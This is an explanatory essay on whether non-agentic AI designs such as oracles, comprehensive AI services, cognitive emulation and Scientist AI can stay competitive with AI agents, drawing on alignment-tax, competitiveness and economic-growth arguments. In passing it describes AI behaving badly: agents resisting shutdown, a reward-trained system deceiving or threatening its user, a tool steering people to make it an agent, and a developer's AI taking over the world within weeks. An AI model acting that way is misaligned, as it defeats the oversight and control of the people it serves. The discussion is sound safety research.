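# How the demand for competitive safety methods shapes research on non-agentic AI

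## What are non-agentic AI designs, and what does it mean for one to be competitive?

Non-agentic AI designs are proposals for AI systems that would be useful without pursuing goals of their own. Researchers have offered them as a safer alternative to AI agents, which choose and take actions over many steps with little human approval. The main concern about agents is that people could lose control of them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that developers do not yet know how to set an agent's goals to avoid unwanted behaviour, and that a capable agent with almost any goal would find it useful to stop people from switching it off. A system without goals would not have this reason to resist being switched off.

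One objection to these designs concerns competition rather than safety. Many AI safety researchers accept the competitiveness premise, that a safety method must add little expense or delay and sacrifice little performance. Otherwise, developers who skip the method will outcompete those who use it, and it will go unused where it matters. An AI system that leaves the acting to people seems to be at a disadvantage by that standard, though the size of the disadvantage depends on what the system gives up and whom it has to compete with.

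### Agents and tools

A route planner and a self-driving car both take a destination and score the possible routes for distance and traffic. The planner then shows the best route on a screen, and the driver can follow it, ask for another or ignore it, whereas the self-driving car drives the route itself.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps to make this point in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group working on the safety of future AI. LessWrong's *Tool AI* credits him with the term "tool AI", meaning a system that computes or advises while people decide and act. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reproduces the passage, which describes both tools and agents as programs with two steps. In the first step, both work out from the available data which action would score highest on some measure. A tool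 then summarises the result for the user, including the action's likely effects and the other options that scored well, while an agent carries the action out. Karnofsky thought this difference made tools much safer, but, as several readers objected at the time, a programmer who has a powerful tool may need to rewrite only the second step to get an agent.

Agency also comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues describe agents as systems that observe their environment and act in it to achieve goals. In their account, how agentic a system is depends on its intelligence, its goal-directedness and its affordances, meaning the range of actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines AI agents similarly, and reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems of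 several coordinated agents that work on complex objectives for long periods with minimal supervision. The debate over non-agentic designs concerns both AI agents and agentic AI.

### Four designs

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied ways of controlling an oracle and judged that even a system this narrow presents considerable challenges.

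Comprehensive AI services (CAIS) is Eric Drexler's model of how general intelligence might arrive. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a growing set of services that each perform a bounded task, such as translation or developing new services. In a 2018 talk of the same name at the EA Global conference, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" in his model serves the same purpose as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

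Cognitive emulation (CoEm) is a proposal by the AI company Conjecture to build systems that reason in human-like steps people can understand. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gives the example of a system that is good at chess for the same reasons that humans are. Developers would also keep these systems' capabilities within the human range.

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose training a system, called Scientist AI, to explain and predict the world without giving it preferences about what happens there. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety argument for the part that makes the predictions. Scientist AI could be used as a guardrail for an agent. It would estimate how likely the agent's proposed action is to do harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if the risk was too high.

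The term "non-agentic" fits these designs only loosely. CAIS permits agents as one class of product among many; Drexler denies only that AI progress needs agents to drive it. A CoEm can take on many kinds of task at a user's direction, much as a human employee can, and the proposal does not restrict it to giving answers. Karnofsky complained that people who discussed oracles usually had in mind an agent in a box, with its own goals but few ways to act on them. Scientist AI fits the label best, but Bengio and colleagues describe how a bad actor could make it agentic by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve some goal, taking the action and feeding back the resulting observations. The 2026 paper likewise acknowledges that its guarantees do not prevent anyone from using the predictor as part of an agentic system.

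The designs limit different components of agency. Oracles have few affordances. Scientist AI is meant to lack goal-directedness, while a CoEm's intelligence is capped. CAIS gives each service a narrow task, which reduces the actions and knowledge it needs.

### What safety costs

The alignment tax is what developers give up by building a safe AI system instead of the best system they could build without regard to safety. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* includes developers' time, extra computing power and lost performance as well as money. It explains that with no tax, developers lose nothing by making their system safe and have no reason to deploy an unsafe one, while with the maximum tax, they lose all the system's usefulness. AISafety.info's *What is an alignment tax* describes the maximum case as a safe system that would take forever to develop, require infinite computing power or be completely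 useless, which leaves a choice between unsafe AI and no AI.

The tax can also be negative. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained with human feedback to follow instructions. On average, human evaluators significantly preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because the original was so hard to steer. That comparison left out content restrictions, which may add their own tax when a model refuses legitimate requests.

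A single figure for the tax doesn't show whether a system takes too long to develop or performs too poorly to be useful. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) treats these problems separately. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems. It is cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build or operate than competing systems, and date-competitive to the extent that developers can create it sooner than its competitors or not much later.

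Leike made a similar list from the developer's perspective. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time and payment for human feedback. His rough guess for InstructGPT was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model (one trained on a large body of text but without alignment training) into a sufficiently aligned one. This took about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time Leike wrote, the team could do it in three by reusing code and data.

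| What goes wrong | Kind of competitiveness (Kokotajlo) | Kind of tax (Leike) |
|---|---|---|
| The system does less, or does it worse | Performance | Performance |
| The system costs more to run | Cost | Performance, when the extra spending makes up for lost ability |
| The system costs more to build | Cost | Development |
| The system arrives later | Date | Time-to-deployment |

The lists part company over running costs because Leike converts lost performance into extra computation. If a safer model must produce two answers to every question, and keep the better one, to do as well as the unaligned model, it costs twice as much to run and the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks, he puts the tax at 40%. (That counts all four answers as extra. Counting only the three beyond the first, as in the case of two answers, gives 30%.)

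This conversion is convenient because it expresses the cost of safety in money, but it works only where more computation can restore what the system has lost. With non-agentic designs, that is often doubtful. An oracle can write a request for a plane ticket, but more computation will not enable it to buy the ticket. Leike also compares a model with its own unaligned version, and an oracle or a Scientist AI may have no such version. It competes with the agents that other companies sell, so Kokotajlo's comparison with competing systems suits these designs better.

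### Three ways to lose

Suppose a firm uses an unrestricted agent that completes 100 office tasks a day at a dollar each. The firm could replace it with any of three safer designs, all invented for this example.

The costlier design completes the same 100 tasks but costs 10% more to run, so the firm pays $110 a day. It is uncompetitive only on cost. Leike thinks a gap of this size might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch between suppliers' models. Engineers could solve the problem by making the design more efficient, a government could subsidise it, or a rule could impose the same expense on every supplier.

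The limited design completes 70 tasks a day at a dollar each, 30% fewer than the agent. The other 30 require an action, such as making a payment, but the design can only advise. A subsidy would do little, because those tasks would remain undone even if the design were free. The firm could have its employees finish them, but at an assumed $5 a task, that would bring the daily bill to $220, more than double the agent's. A quicker way for people to approve and carry out the advice would help, as would a different customer. A laboratory that wants forecasts and hypotheses, for example, may have no use for the missing tasks.

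The late design matches the agent on tasks and price but becomes available two years after it, and a lower price can't help before then. To compete, its developers would have needed an earlier start, more researchers, or competitors willing to wait. The agent will probably also have improved by then, so a design that matches today's agent may perform much worse than the one on sale.

Which of these failures is fatal depends on the contest. Kokotajlo illustrates this with three scenarios, which he does not present as the most likely. In one, a single project's AI improves so rapidly that whoever controls it gains a decisive advantage. A rival system that is twice as capable and half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build, whereas a more expensive system that is ready in time would probably be fine. In another, AI agents come to dominate the economy over several decades,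 so the completion date hardly matters, while differences in price and performance have years to take effect. In the, third, powerful factions struggle for almost a decade, and the quality of each side's AI advisers matters far more than their price. This scenario would suit a good oracle better than the other two, because an oracle provides advice.

Some uses of AI are not part of a market. Leike considers AI systems that do alignment research for their own developer. If that research would cost 1% of the budget for developing the next AI system, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%. He says that, depending on the numbers, a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable for such work. Delay would still be a serious problem, because safety research has to keep up with the systems it is meant to make safe. A design that no business would buy might therefore be affordable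 as a research assistant if it is ready in time.

Developers can respond to an alignment tax by reducing it or by paying it, a distinction that LessWrong attributes to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and a leading advocate of the competitiveness premise. Paying it can mean persuading individual developers to accept the tax or, according to the EA Forum entry on the subject, coordinating so that whole groups can pay it. In a competitive world, rivals will not pay the tax, so only methods with a low tax come into use. In a coordinated world, agreements, rules or shared restraint make all leading developers pay it.

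Coordination would help the three hypothetical designs to different degrees. The more expensive design would no longer lose customers, because every supplier would bear the same 10% extra cost. Society would still wait two years for the benefits of the late design, but its developers would not lose the market while they worked. The limited design would also be protected from competitors, but someone would still have to do the 30 tasks it cannot do.

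## Why were safety methods required to be cheap, and how does that rule out whole designs?

Paul Christiano's *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* is one of the clearest statements of the competitiveness premise. Christiano, who later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team, published it in February 2017, before the language models that companies now sell as agents existed. He listed the lines of research he thought most promising and required any solution to be secure, competitive and scalable.

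### The three requirements

A secure method works acceptably even when an adversary can influence the AI system's surroundings. Christiano hopes only that the system will never respond to a bad input by trying to hurt people, at least while humans keep physical control of the hardware and the training process. He does not expect it to perform well under attack.

A competitive method has a low alignment tax and also places few restrictions on how developers build their systems.

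A scalable method keeps working as the underlying learning systems become much more powerful. Christiano's earlier post *Scalable AI control* describes a method that does not scale, in which an AI system learns from rewards that its user gives by pressing a button whenever it does a task well. This works while the user can judge the results. Once the system is a world-class party planner, it will produce plans that look good to the user but may not lead to good parties. It may also deceive or threaten the user to get more reward. Developers could patch the method each time the system improved, but the patches would take time and money, so a method that does not scale can also become uncompetitive.

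Few proposals meet all three requirements. Christiano wrote that taking them seriously would "substantially narrow our focus", and said this was why his lists of promising approaches were so short. The scalability requirement alone probably rules out any method that depends on engineers writing a reward function by hand. Because the requirements exclude so much, he wanted readers to challenge them in their strong form rather than quietly accept a weaker one.

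### A share that falls towards zero

Christiano's ideal is a safe AI system as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means. His more precise criterion for success is that the overhead of safety should be sublinear, meaning that the share of resources spent on alignment research and on running the safety measures falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful.

Suppose a project's budget is a proxy for the power of its AI system, and consider two hypothetical safety methods. Method A's cost grows tenfold whenever the budget grows a hundredfold, while method B always costs 5% of the budget.

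| Project budget | Method A: safety cost | Method A: share | Method B: safety cost | Method B: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $200,000 | 20% | $50,000 | 5% |
| $100 million | $2 million | 2% | $5 million | 5% |
| $10 billion | $20 million | 0.2% | $500 million | 5% |

Method A meets the criterion despite its high initial overhead, while Method B never does, although many developers might happily accept a 5% overhead. Christiano is more relaxed about constant overhead elsewhere. In *Scalable AI control*, he says a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy would seem great. In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, another early post, he thinks there is a good chance society could handle a 10% efficiency gap between safe and unsafe systems, and sees no need for researchers to eliminate it. The falling-share criterion is therefore best read as his standard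 for complete success, since he thinks a method that misses it could still be good enough.

A design that relies on people to approve or carry out its advice is harder to keep competitive, because its relative cost can rise. Christiano points out that as AI becomes cheaper compared with human labour, the penalty for involving people grows, until an efficient system can use hardly any human labour. Krueger (2023), in *Sociotechnical AI safety*, likewise expected that keeping a human in the loop would become very hard and very expensive. If a task costs $1 in computation and a person's check costs another $1, the check doubles the price. If computation then falls to 10 cents while the check still costs $1, the supervised system costs $1.10, 11 times as much as the unsupervised one. This example assumes one check per task, though, and a person who could check a hundred tasks at once would cost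 far less per task.

### Knowing what a restriction costs

Christiano gives two independent reasons for insisting on competitiveness. One is that it is easy to tell when a method is plausibly competitive, but very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive method will be. If a proposal forbids developers to use some technique, researchers can see at once that it is not competitive in general. But they cannot tell in advance how much it gives up, because that depends on how useful the forbidden technique turns out to be.

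Christiano thinks that when the future is uncertain, it is easy to decide that a method will probably be all right and turn out to be too optimistic. Researchers who hold methods to the stricter standard have less room for this mistake. He adds that a method that works with every technique researchers can foresee is also more likely to work with the ones they can't.

The history of AI since 2017 gives this worry some support. A safety researcher who proposed avoiding very large neural networks trained on internet text in 2017 would have had little idea how much this would limit a system's capabilities. Within a few years, most leading AI systems were built on such networks, and a design without them would have fallen far behind.

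### Using a costly method alone

The other reason is that an uncompetitive method can be expected to prevent trouble only if developers coordinate. If one developer uses it alone, others will go on building more efficient systems without it. If nobody knows how to build AI that is both safe and competitive, developers have to give up some efficiency to keep reliable control. The most efficient systems will then come, by default, from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or from people who want unaligned AI.

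In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano assumes that people who invest in unsafe but more efficient AI earn more and reinvest their earnings, so their resources compound faster than everyone else's. He estimates that a tenfold advantage in productivity would multiply their share of influence by 30 to 1,000 in a decade, depending on whether the comparison is with average economic growth or with the returns on other investments. He does not state the growth rates, but 3.5% and 7% a year roughly reproduce his figures. Ten times those rates, compounded continuously for ten years, multiplies resources by e^3.5 ≈ 33 and e^7 ≈ 1,100. Even a very small group of investors in unsafe AI could soon have great influence at such rates.

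Governments could prevent this by requiring every developer to invest enough in alignment, or by restricting which kinds of AI anyone may deploy. Christiano accepts that such rules might work but thinks they would be hard to enforce even within one country. Enforcing them across countries would be harder, because a country that held back its own AI industry would risk losing its position to a less careful one.

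Individual users would have little reason to hold back from using AI either. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano asks what else people would delegate their work to. They might dislike the effect AI systems were having on the world but have no other way to get things done as efficiently. Krueger describes the incentive problem in terms of a common good. A developer who reduces the risk of human extinction bears the burden of doing so, while everyone benefits, so developers will invest too little.

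### From a forbidden technique to an excluded design

The two reasons rule out whole designs only in combination. The coordination problem rules out methods too burdensome for competitors to accept, but a restriction that added a 1% burden would need very little coordination. The difficulty of predicting burdens would matter little if every developer had to bear them anyway. Together, the reasons exclude a great deal because developers won't use a method that is too burdensome and researchers can't tell in advance which restrictions will be, so the prudent course is to avoid methods that restrict developers at all.

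Christiano makes the point about a technique he calls X, without saying what it is. If X is autonomous action, the argument runs as follows:

1. A competitive design has to match the best AI that anyone could build by any means, including an agent.
2. A non-agentic design forbids its developers to build an agent.
3. It therefore gives up whatever advantage comes from acting autonomously.
4. Nobody can say reliably how large that advantage will be.
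5. Since it may be too large for competitors to forgo, researchers should look for a method without the restriction.

No one has to build the design or compare its work with an agent's to rule it out. A design that would be 2% less valuable than an agent fails in the same way as one that would be 90% less valuable.

The argument affects the four designs differently. An oracle doesn't act at all, so it fails at the second step. Scientist AI also fails there if developers are meant to build it in place of agents. If it is added to an agent as a guardrail, only the expense and delay it adds would need to be justified. Comprehensive AI services permits agents as products, so the argument against banning agents doesn't apply to it. Cognitive emulation has a different problem because its developers would deliberately keep its capabilities within the human range.

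In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano objects to such a limit using the example of a car that learns by copying human drivers. A person takes hundreds of milliseconds to react to the brake lights of the car in front, and a system that copies people will copy that delay, however good its learning becomes. A system with the goal of driving smoothly and safely could learn to brake at once, so the copy falls further behind as AI improves. He also thinks a general limit on superhuman performance would waste a huge amount of value and would last only while everyone with access to AI agreed to "pull their punches".

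The competitiveness premise counts more against designs that cannot act, or cannot exceed human ability, than against designs that lack long-term goals, and it is not an argument for giving AI systems such goals. In *Research directions in AI control*, Christiano finds what he calls act-based approaches significantly more promising than goal-directed ones. An act-based system is meant to choose each action by what its user would want it to do, without a long-term goal of its own. It can still carry out tasks, so its developers give up much less than an oracle's developers do.

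### Does an unknown cost justify exclusion?

Whether an unknown cost is a good reason to look elsewhere depends on the alternatives. Suppose researchers can choose between two projects. One is a restrictive design that is certain to be safe but might cost 10% more than an unsafe system, twice as much or ten times as much, with equal probability. If society's chances of accepting those costs are 80%, 40% and 5%, the design has about a 42% chance of being used. The other is an unrestricted method that everyone would adopt, but that researchers have only a 30% chance of getting to work. On these invented figures, the restrictive design is the better choice, but it would be the worse one if the unrestricted method had a 60% chance of working.

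Christiano could fairly object that the figures for society are the sort of guess he distrusts, but the chance of finding an unrestricted method is also a guess. Until he sees hard obstructions, he thinks there is a significant probability that researchers can meet all three requirements, or nearly meet them. Optimism can distort that estimate as easily as an estimate of costs.

He is also more patient with some uncompetitive methods than with others. In the 2017 post, he acknowledges that existing ways of learning what people want from their behaviour or feedback are "not yet competitive, scalable, or secure", but he keeps them on the list because they could plausibly improve. The difference makes sense because further research might make human feedback more competitive, whereas an oracle that learned to act would no longer be an oracle. Although that restriction is permanent, research could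 still reduce the disadvantage it creates, for example by making it quicker for people to check an oracle's advice and act on it.

Leike had a working system to examine when he estimated the alignment tax for InstructGPT. Researchers could make similar estimates for non-agentic designs by building them and giving them the same work as agents. If they exclude the designs at the outset, they will lack the evidence that could show whether the exclusion was right. An EA Forum post on how hard alignment may be makes a related complaint about alignment in general, that researchers do not know whether the tax is high or low and that discussions have neglected this uncertainty.

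A trial on today's tasks might show that an oracle is nearly as useful as an agent without showing that it will remain so when agents are more capable. This problem is why Christiano is interested in scalability. *A possible stance for AI control research* nevertheless recommends trying out methods on existing AI systems, partly because experience with a working version makes it easier to analyse how the method will fare later. Researchers could do the same with a non-agentic design, measuring its disadvantages repeatedly as both it and its competitors improve.

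### If the requirements are impossible

Christiano did not claim that anyone could meet the three requirements. If they proved impossible, he wanted researchers to find out precisely why, because that knowledge would guide less ambitious research and help people build institutions to cope with imperfect methods. Until then, he preferred to aim for all three and weaken them only slightly if necessary.

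In a comment under the reposted version, a reader objected that this plan might never reach its second stage, because researchers could spend years on a requirement without meeting it or finding any fundamental obstacle to it. For example, nobody might ever prove that an AI system is robust, even though the systems people train are robust enough never to fail catastrophically. Competitiveness could present the same problem. Safety might add a 30% overhead made up of many small parts, none of which anyone can show to be unavoidable. Researchers would then keep trying to remove them, and would put off work on methods with a 30% overhead until someone proved that a lower one was impossible.

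Christiano also concedes that society will eventually be able and willing to give up some efficiency for reliable alignment. Coordination gets harder as the loss of efficiency grows, so he wants researchers to keep the loss as small as they can. That is a good reason to prefer the more efficient of two equally safe methods, but not to ignore every method that loses efficiency. It is also a reason to measure the losses, since governments negotiating a limit on autonomous AI would want to know what they were asking their industries to give up. Estimates for the designs that the premise excludes would be among the most useful.

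In *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, Christiano thinks society could probably handle an efficiency gap of 10% but probably not one of ten times. He therefore expects more benefit from raising a safe system's efficiency from 10% to 90% of the best available than from raising it from 1% to 10%. On this view, it matters a great deal whether a non-agentic design achieves 10%, 50% or 90% of an agent's efficiency, but researchers can't determine this from the 2017 argument.

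### Paying the tax, reducing it or being ahead

By 2020 Christiano was describing the choice as paying the alignment tax or reducing it. According to LessWrong, researchers can reduce it either by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing the algorithms that are already easy to align so that they catch up with the others.

Work on a better oracle or a more capable Scientist AI could reduce the alignment tax by starting with a system whose safety looks more manageable and trying to make it more useful. Under the 2017 ideal, alignment methods should not force developers to use particular techniques, which left less room for such work. Because the tax is a matter of degree, a restrictive design can make progress by lowering it, even if it never reaches zero. Lowering the tax also helps because developers need far less willingness to pay a tax of 10% than one of 200%.

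A developer that is ahead of its competitors may be able to use a safety method that makes it less competitive. In *Confused about AI research as a means of addressing AI risk*, Rose (2019) asked on the EA Forum how safety research was supposed to survive competition, and compared it to starting a company that makes extremely safe cars which nobody buys. Christiano replied on 17 March 2019 that buyers care somewhat about safety, that legislators may regulate it, and that if there are only a few developers, they might all invest in it when the moral case is clear and the cost is low. He wrote that if the leading developers are willing to invest, they could survive a loss of competitiveness in line with the size of their lead, although the real situation is messier.

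Christiano had already given a numerical example in *Technical and social approaches to AI safety*, where he imagined AI improving so quickly that the first developer could take over the world in a week. If its safe system were ten times less efficient, this would take ten weeks, and the developer would finish first only if it were more than nine weeks ahead of its competitors. Christiano considered such rapid progress unlikely and doubted that such a takeover would be feasible or desirable.

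In slower races, a lead makes up for a one-time delay better than for a permanent loss of productivity. A developer that is a year ahead can spend six months on safety once and still be six months ahead. If its system is permanently 30% less productive, however, competitors will keep gaining on it after the first year. The developer may also misjudge its lead, since competitors have reasons to keep their progress secret. Christiano's version of this strategy therefore requires the leading project to stay ahead indefinitely, or at least until it has found a method that is both safe and efficient. An uncompetitive design could be useful in the meantime, as long as the lead lasted until the project found that method.

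## How large is the economic advantage of AI agents?

The competitiveness premise counts against non-agentic designs only if agents are worth much more than AI systems that advise people. A subsidy or a little coordination could make up for a difference of 2%, but probably not for a tenfold one. Christiano makes his argument without estimating the difference. Other writers have given reasons to expect a large one, and the research organisation RAND has published a model that estimates its size.

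### Acting and thinking

The independent researcher Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will beat tools at both getting things done and thinking.

His argument about getting things done starts with the delay people cause. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the system's speed. A competitor that leaves the person out has no such limit, and its lead grows as AI gets faster.

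People who work with a program may also stop adding anything useful. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he still expects constant pressure to adopt them, because customers would rather be driven to their destination than given good directions.

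Gwern considers the argument about thinking more important. A system can learn faster if it chooses what to learn from. Suppose it has to find the point on a line where one category ends and another begins, to within a thousandth of the line's length. It needs about a thousand examples if they are picked at random. If it can always ask about the middle of the uncertain range, each answer halves that range, so ten answers are enough. Gwern applies the same reasoning to choosing how long to compute, which settings to train with and which experiments to run.

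He also gives practical examples. AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, first learned to predict moves from records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then surpassed human level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the records. YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one that also accounted for how its recommendations would affect later viewing. The project's lead author called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

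A more general argument is that an agent can do whatever a tool does, because it can choose only to answer questions. If it has had enough training to learn when acting helps, it should perform at least as well as the tool on every task. This argument doesn't show how much better the agent will be. It also leaves out that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train, as Gwern acknowledges.

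His argument about thinking also depends on a very broad idea of action. He counts attention as an action, which lets a neural network give more weight to some parts of its input than to others, but a language model that only answers questions has attention too. Engineers can also let a program choose its training examples without letting it spend money or send emails. An oracle could therefore have most of these benefits. It could not run its own experiments in the world, such as moving a robot arm until it learns to grip an object. People could run the experiments for it, but more slowly.

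Stuart Armstrong, who studied ways of controlling oracles, argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might itself recommend being turned into an agent. If someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control, those resources include the tool, which may be cleverer than anyone they employ. For almost any goal, the best plan may therefore be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues it. A tool could also become an agent as a side effect of a complicated plan, or because people come to consult it constantly and always follow its advice.

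One commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited task and then stop would not create an agent that keeps going. The reply was that a tool can stop as soon as it has suggested a plan, and the plan may still be to turn the tool into an agent. Another commenter defended the argument for a toy example but said the real question was whether it applies to actual systems.

Taken as a claim about economics, Armstrong's argument assumes much of what it would have to prove. Using the tool as an agent is the best plan only if an agent achieves more than people who follow the tool's advice, and Armstrong does not estimate how much more. The argument also applies only when someone asks for a plan. If an engineer asks how likely a bridge is to fail, the tool gives a probability, not a plan that could include using it as an agent.

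### How much of the intelligence comes from agency?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a different account of where an agent's abilities come from in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). A person with a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no aims of its own. Barak thinks a language model trained to predict text can similarly provide intelligence to a person or an AI agent. In a comment under the post, he describes a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4. The predictive model accounts for 99.9% of the computation used to build the agent, and the training and instructions that make it an agent are a small addition.

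Barak argues that prediction is much easier to scale up than learning from rewards. A developer can train a model on trillions of words of existing text, but a model that has to act and wait for a reward completes far fewer training steps. If intelligence grows with the computation spent on training, most of a model's intelligence will come from prediction.

This is a reply to Gwern's argument about thinking. Barak accepts Gwern's argument about acting, and says he does not claim that tools alone could provide the same economic benefits. His account even implies that agents are harder to avoid, since a thin agentic layer should be easy to add. One reader pointed out that people can very easily turn a predictive model into an agent, and that competition pushes them to do so. Readers had raised much the same objection to Karnofsky's tool AI proposal in 2012.

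Since late 2024, developers have put far more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much computation on it for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. According to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025), this was as much as xAI used for pretraining. The two amounts may be equal in chip time but not in operations performed. The research institute Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5 to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and at 15 to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, a chip performs half as many operations per hour in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

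Other developers have moved in the same direction. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Cursor, which makes AI programming software, as saying that training its Composer 1.5 model after pretraining took more computation than the pretraining itself. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of OpenAI's progress to reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, because the company kept using the same base model, GPT-4o. Barak's 99.9% figure is therefore out of date for models like these.

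Pretraining still matters a great deal. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments that split a fixed amount of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. When the total was small, the best split used nearly all of it for pretraining, because reinforcement learning could improve a weak starting model only a little. For a tiny model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total grew. In larger models, additional reinforcement learning hardly improved the chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts and could reduce it, while more pretraining could improve that chance more.

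Reinforcement learning does not always produce an agent. A model trained this way to solve mathematical problems may still only answer questions, while one trained to use a web browser is learning to act. Reinforcement learning has weakened Barak's claim that nearly all the intelligence comes from prediction, but much of what it adds would also improve an oracle. A non-agentic design would lose those gains only if it ruled out reinforcement learning altogether.

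### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compares two imaginary versions of an advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI only assists people. In Agent World, AI agents can do any job at least as well as a person, and more agents can be created as needed. Sytsma assumes that the agents are safe and that the economy adjusts to them without disruption, so he presents the result as an upper limit on the benefits.

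Output in the model depends on capital, such as machines and buildings, and on labour multiplied by the level of technology. Capital has a weight of 0.35 and technology-adjusted labour a weight of 0.65, so 10% more labour yields about 6.4% more output. Labour in Tool World consists only of human workers, while labour in Agent World also includes AI agents, each counted as equivalent to between one and ten people.

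In the model, the number of agents is the amount of computing hardware multiplied by how many agents each unit can run. Society spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output on this hardware, and the price falls by 15% a year. Starting between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also raises the number of agents per unit, which represents agents helping to create more agents. By 2045, a dollar buys about 26 times as much hardware as in 2025. At the strongest setting, each unit also runs 26 times as many agents, so the same dollar supports roughly 670 times as many.

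Technology advances faster when more researchers work on it, but new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive. In Agent World, each agent that does research does the work of one to 20 human researchers.

Nobody knows the right values for most of these quantities, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations.

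| | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's by 2045. A few extreme runs pull that average up, including some in which Agent World is thousands of times richer or more. Compounding the median growth rates for 20 years gives a ratio of about 1.65, which is a better guide to a typical run.

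The gap also takes time to open, with Agent World starting to pull away within 10 to 15 years in most runs. Sytsma discounts later output by 8% a year. With this discounting, Tool World would need benefits worth 10 to 23% of its output over the whole period to be as attractive as Agent World. That is 1.2 to 2.8 times the economy's output in 2025, with the lower figure for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. Sytsma thinks relatively cautious estimates of the value of safety could justify giving up that much output, though the benefits needed would be larger if the growth gap persisted after 2045.

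The number of agents that a unit of hardware can run affects the results most, and Sytsma's highest value for it is a thousand times his lowest. The agents' productivity in research and the share of output that society spends on hardware also matter a lot. In about 2% of runs, agents are so few and inefficient that Tool World grows slightly faster.

Most of the benefit comes when agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce. The growth advantage in 2045 is then between 15 and more than 30 percentage points a year, depending on the passage of the report. Agents add little when they make up less than a quarter of researchers.

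Sytsma lists many omissions, including unemployment, energy limits, and trade or conflict between countries. He also assumes that an agent can fully replace a person. If agents need people to work alongside them, the size of the human workforce will limit growth in Agent World too. He notes that studies of current AI, such as one by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, suggest it complements human labour, which fits Tool World better.

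Sytsma's model also understates the benefit of tools by assuming that they directly help only researchers, who start at 0.5% of the workforce. Accountants and nurses, for example, gain nothing until the research improves technology in general. Yet Sytsma cites estimates that AI tools raise productivity by 14 to 60% in a range of occupations. If tools made every worker 30% more productive, the model's formula would give about 19% more output, even without further investment, compared with Tool World's gain of 3% over an economy without AI. Correcting this assumption would narrow the gap between the two worlds but not close it.

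The growth model also has no competing firms, so it can't be used to estimate how many customers a developer would lose by selling an adviser while others sold agents, which developers want to know. It estimates what a whole economy would gain from agents, which matters to a government deciding whether to restrict them.

### Better models or more autonomy?

AI in RAND's Agent World is more autonomous than AI in its Tool World, but it is also far more capable, because Sytsma equates Agent World with artificial general intelligence and Tool World with narrow, specialised systems. The model does not include a world in which AI is as capable as in Agent World but only advises people, so the comparison does not show how much autonomy alone is worth.

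Suppose a firm's staff complete 50 tasks a day with advice from an old AI model. The firm then switches to a new model that works as an agent, and 100 tasks are completed a day. If the staff could have completed 80 with advice from the new model, 30 of the additional tasks come from the better model and only 20 from its autonomy. With a non-agentic model of the same quality, the firm would lose those 20. A fair estimate requires all three numbers, but comparing the old adviser with the new agent leaves out how many tasks the staff could complete with advice from the new model.

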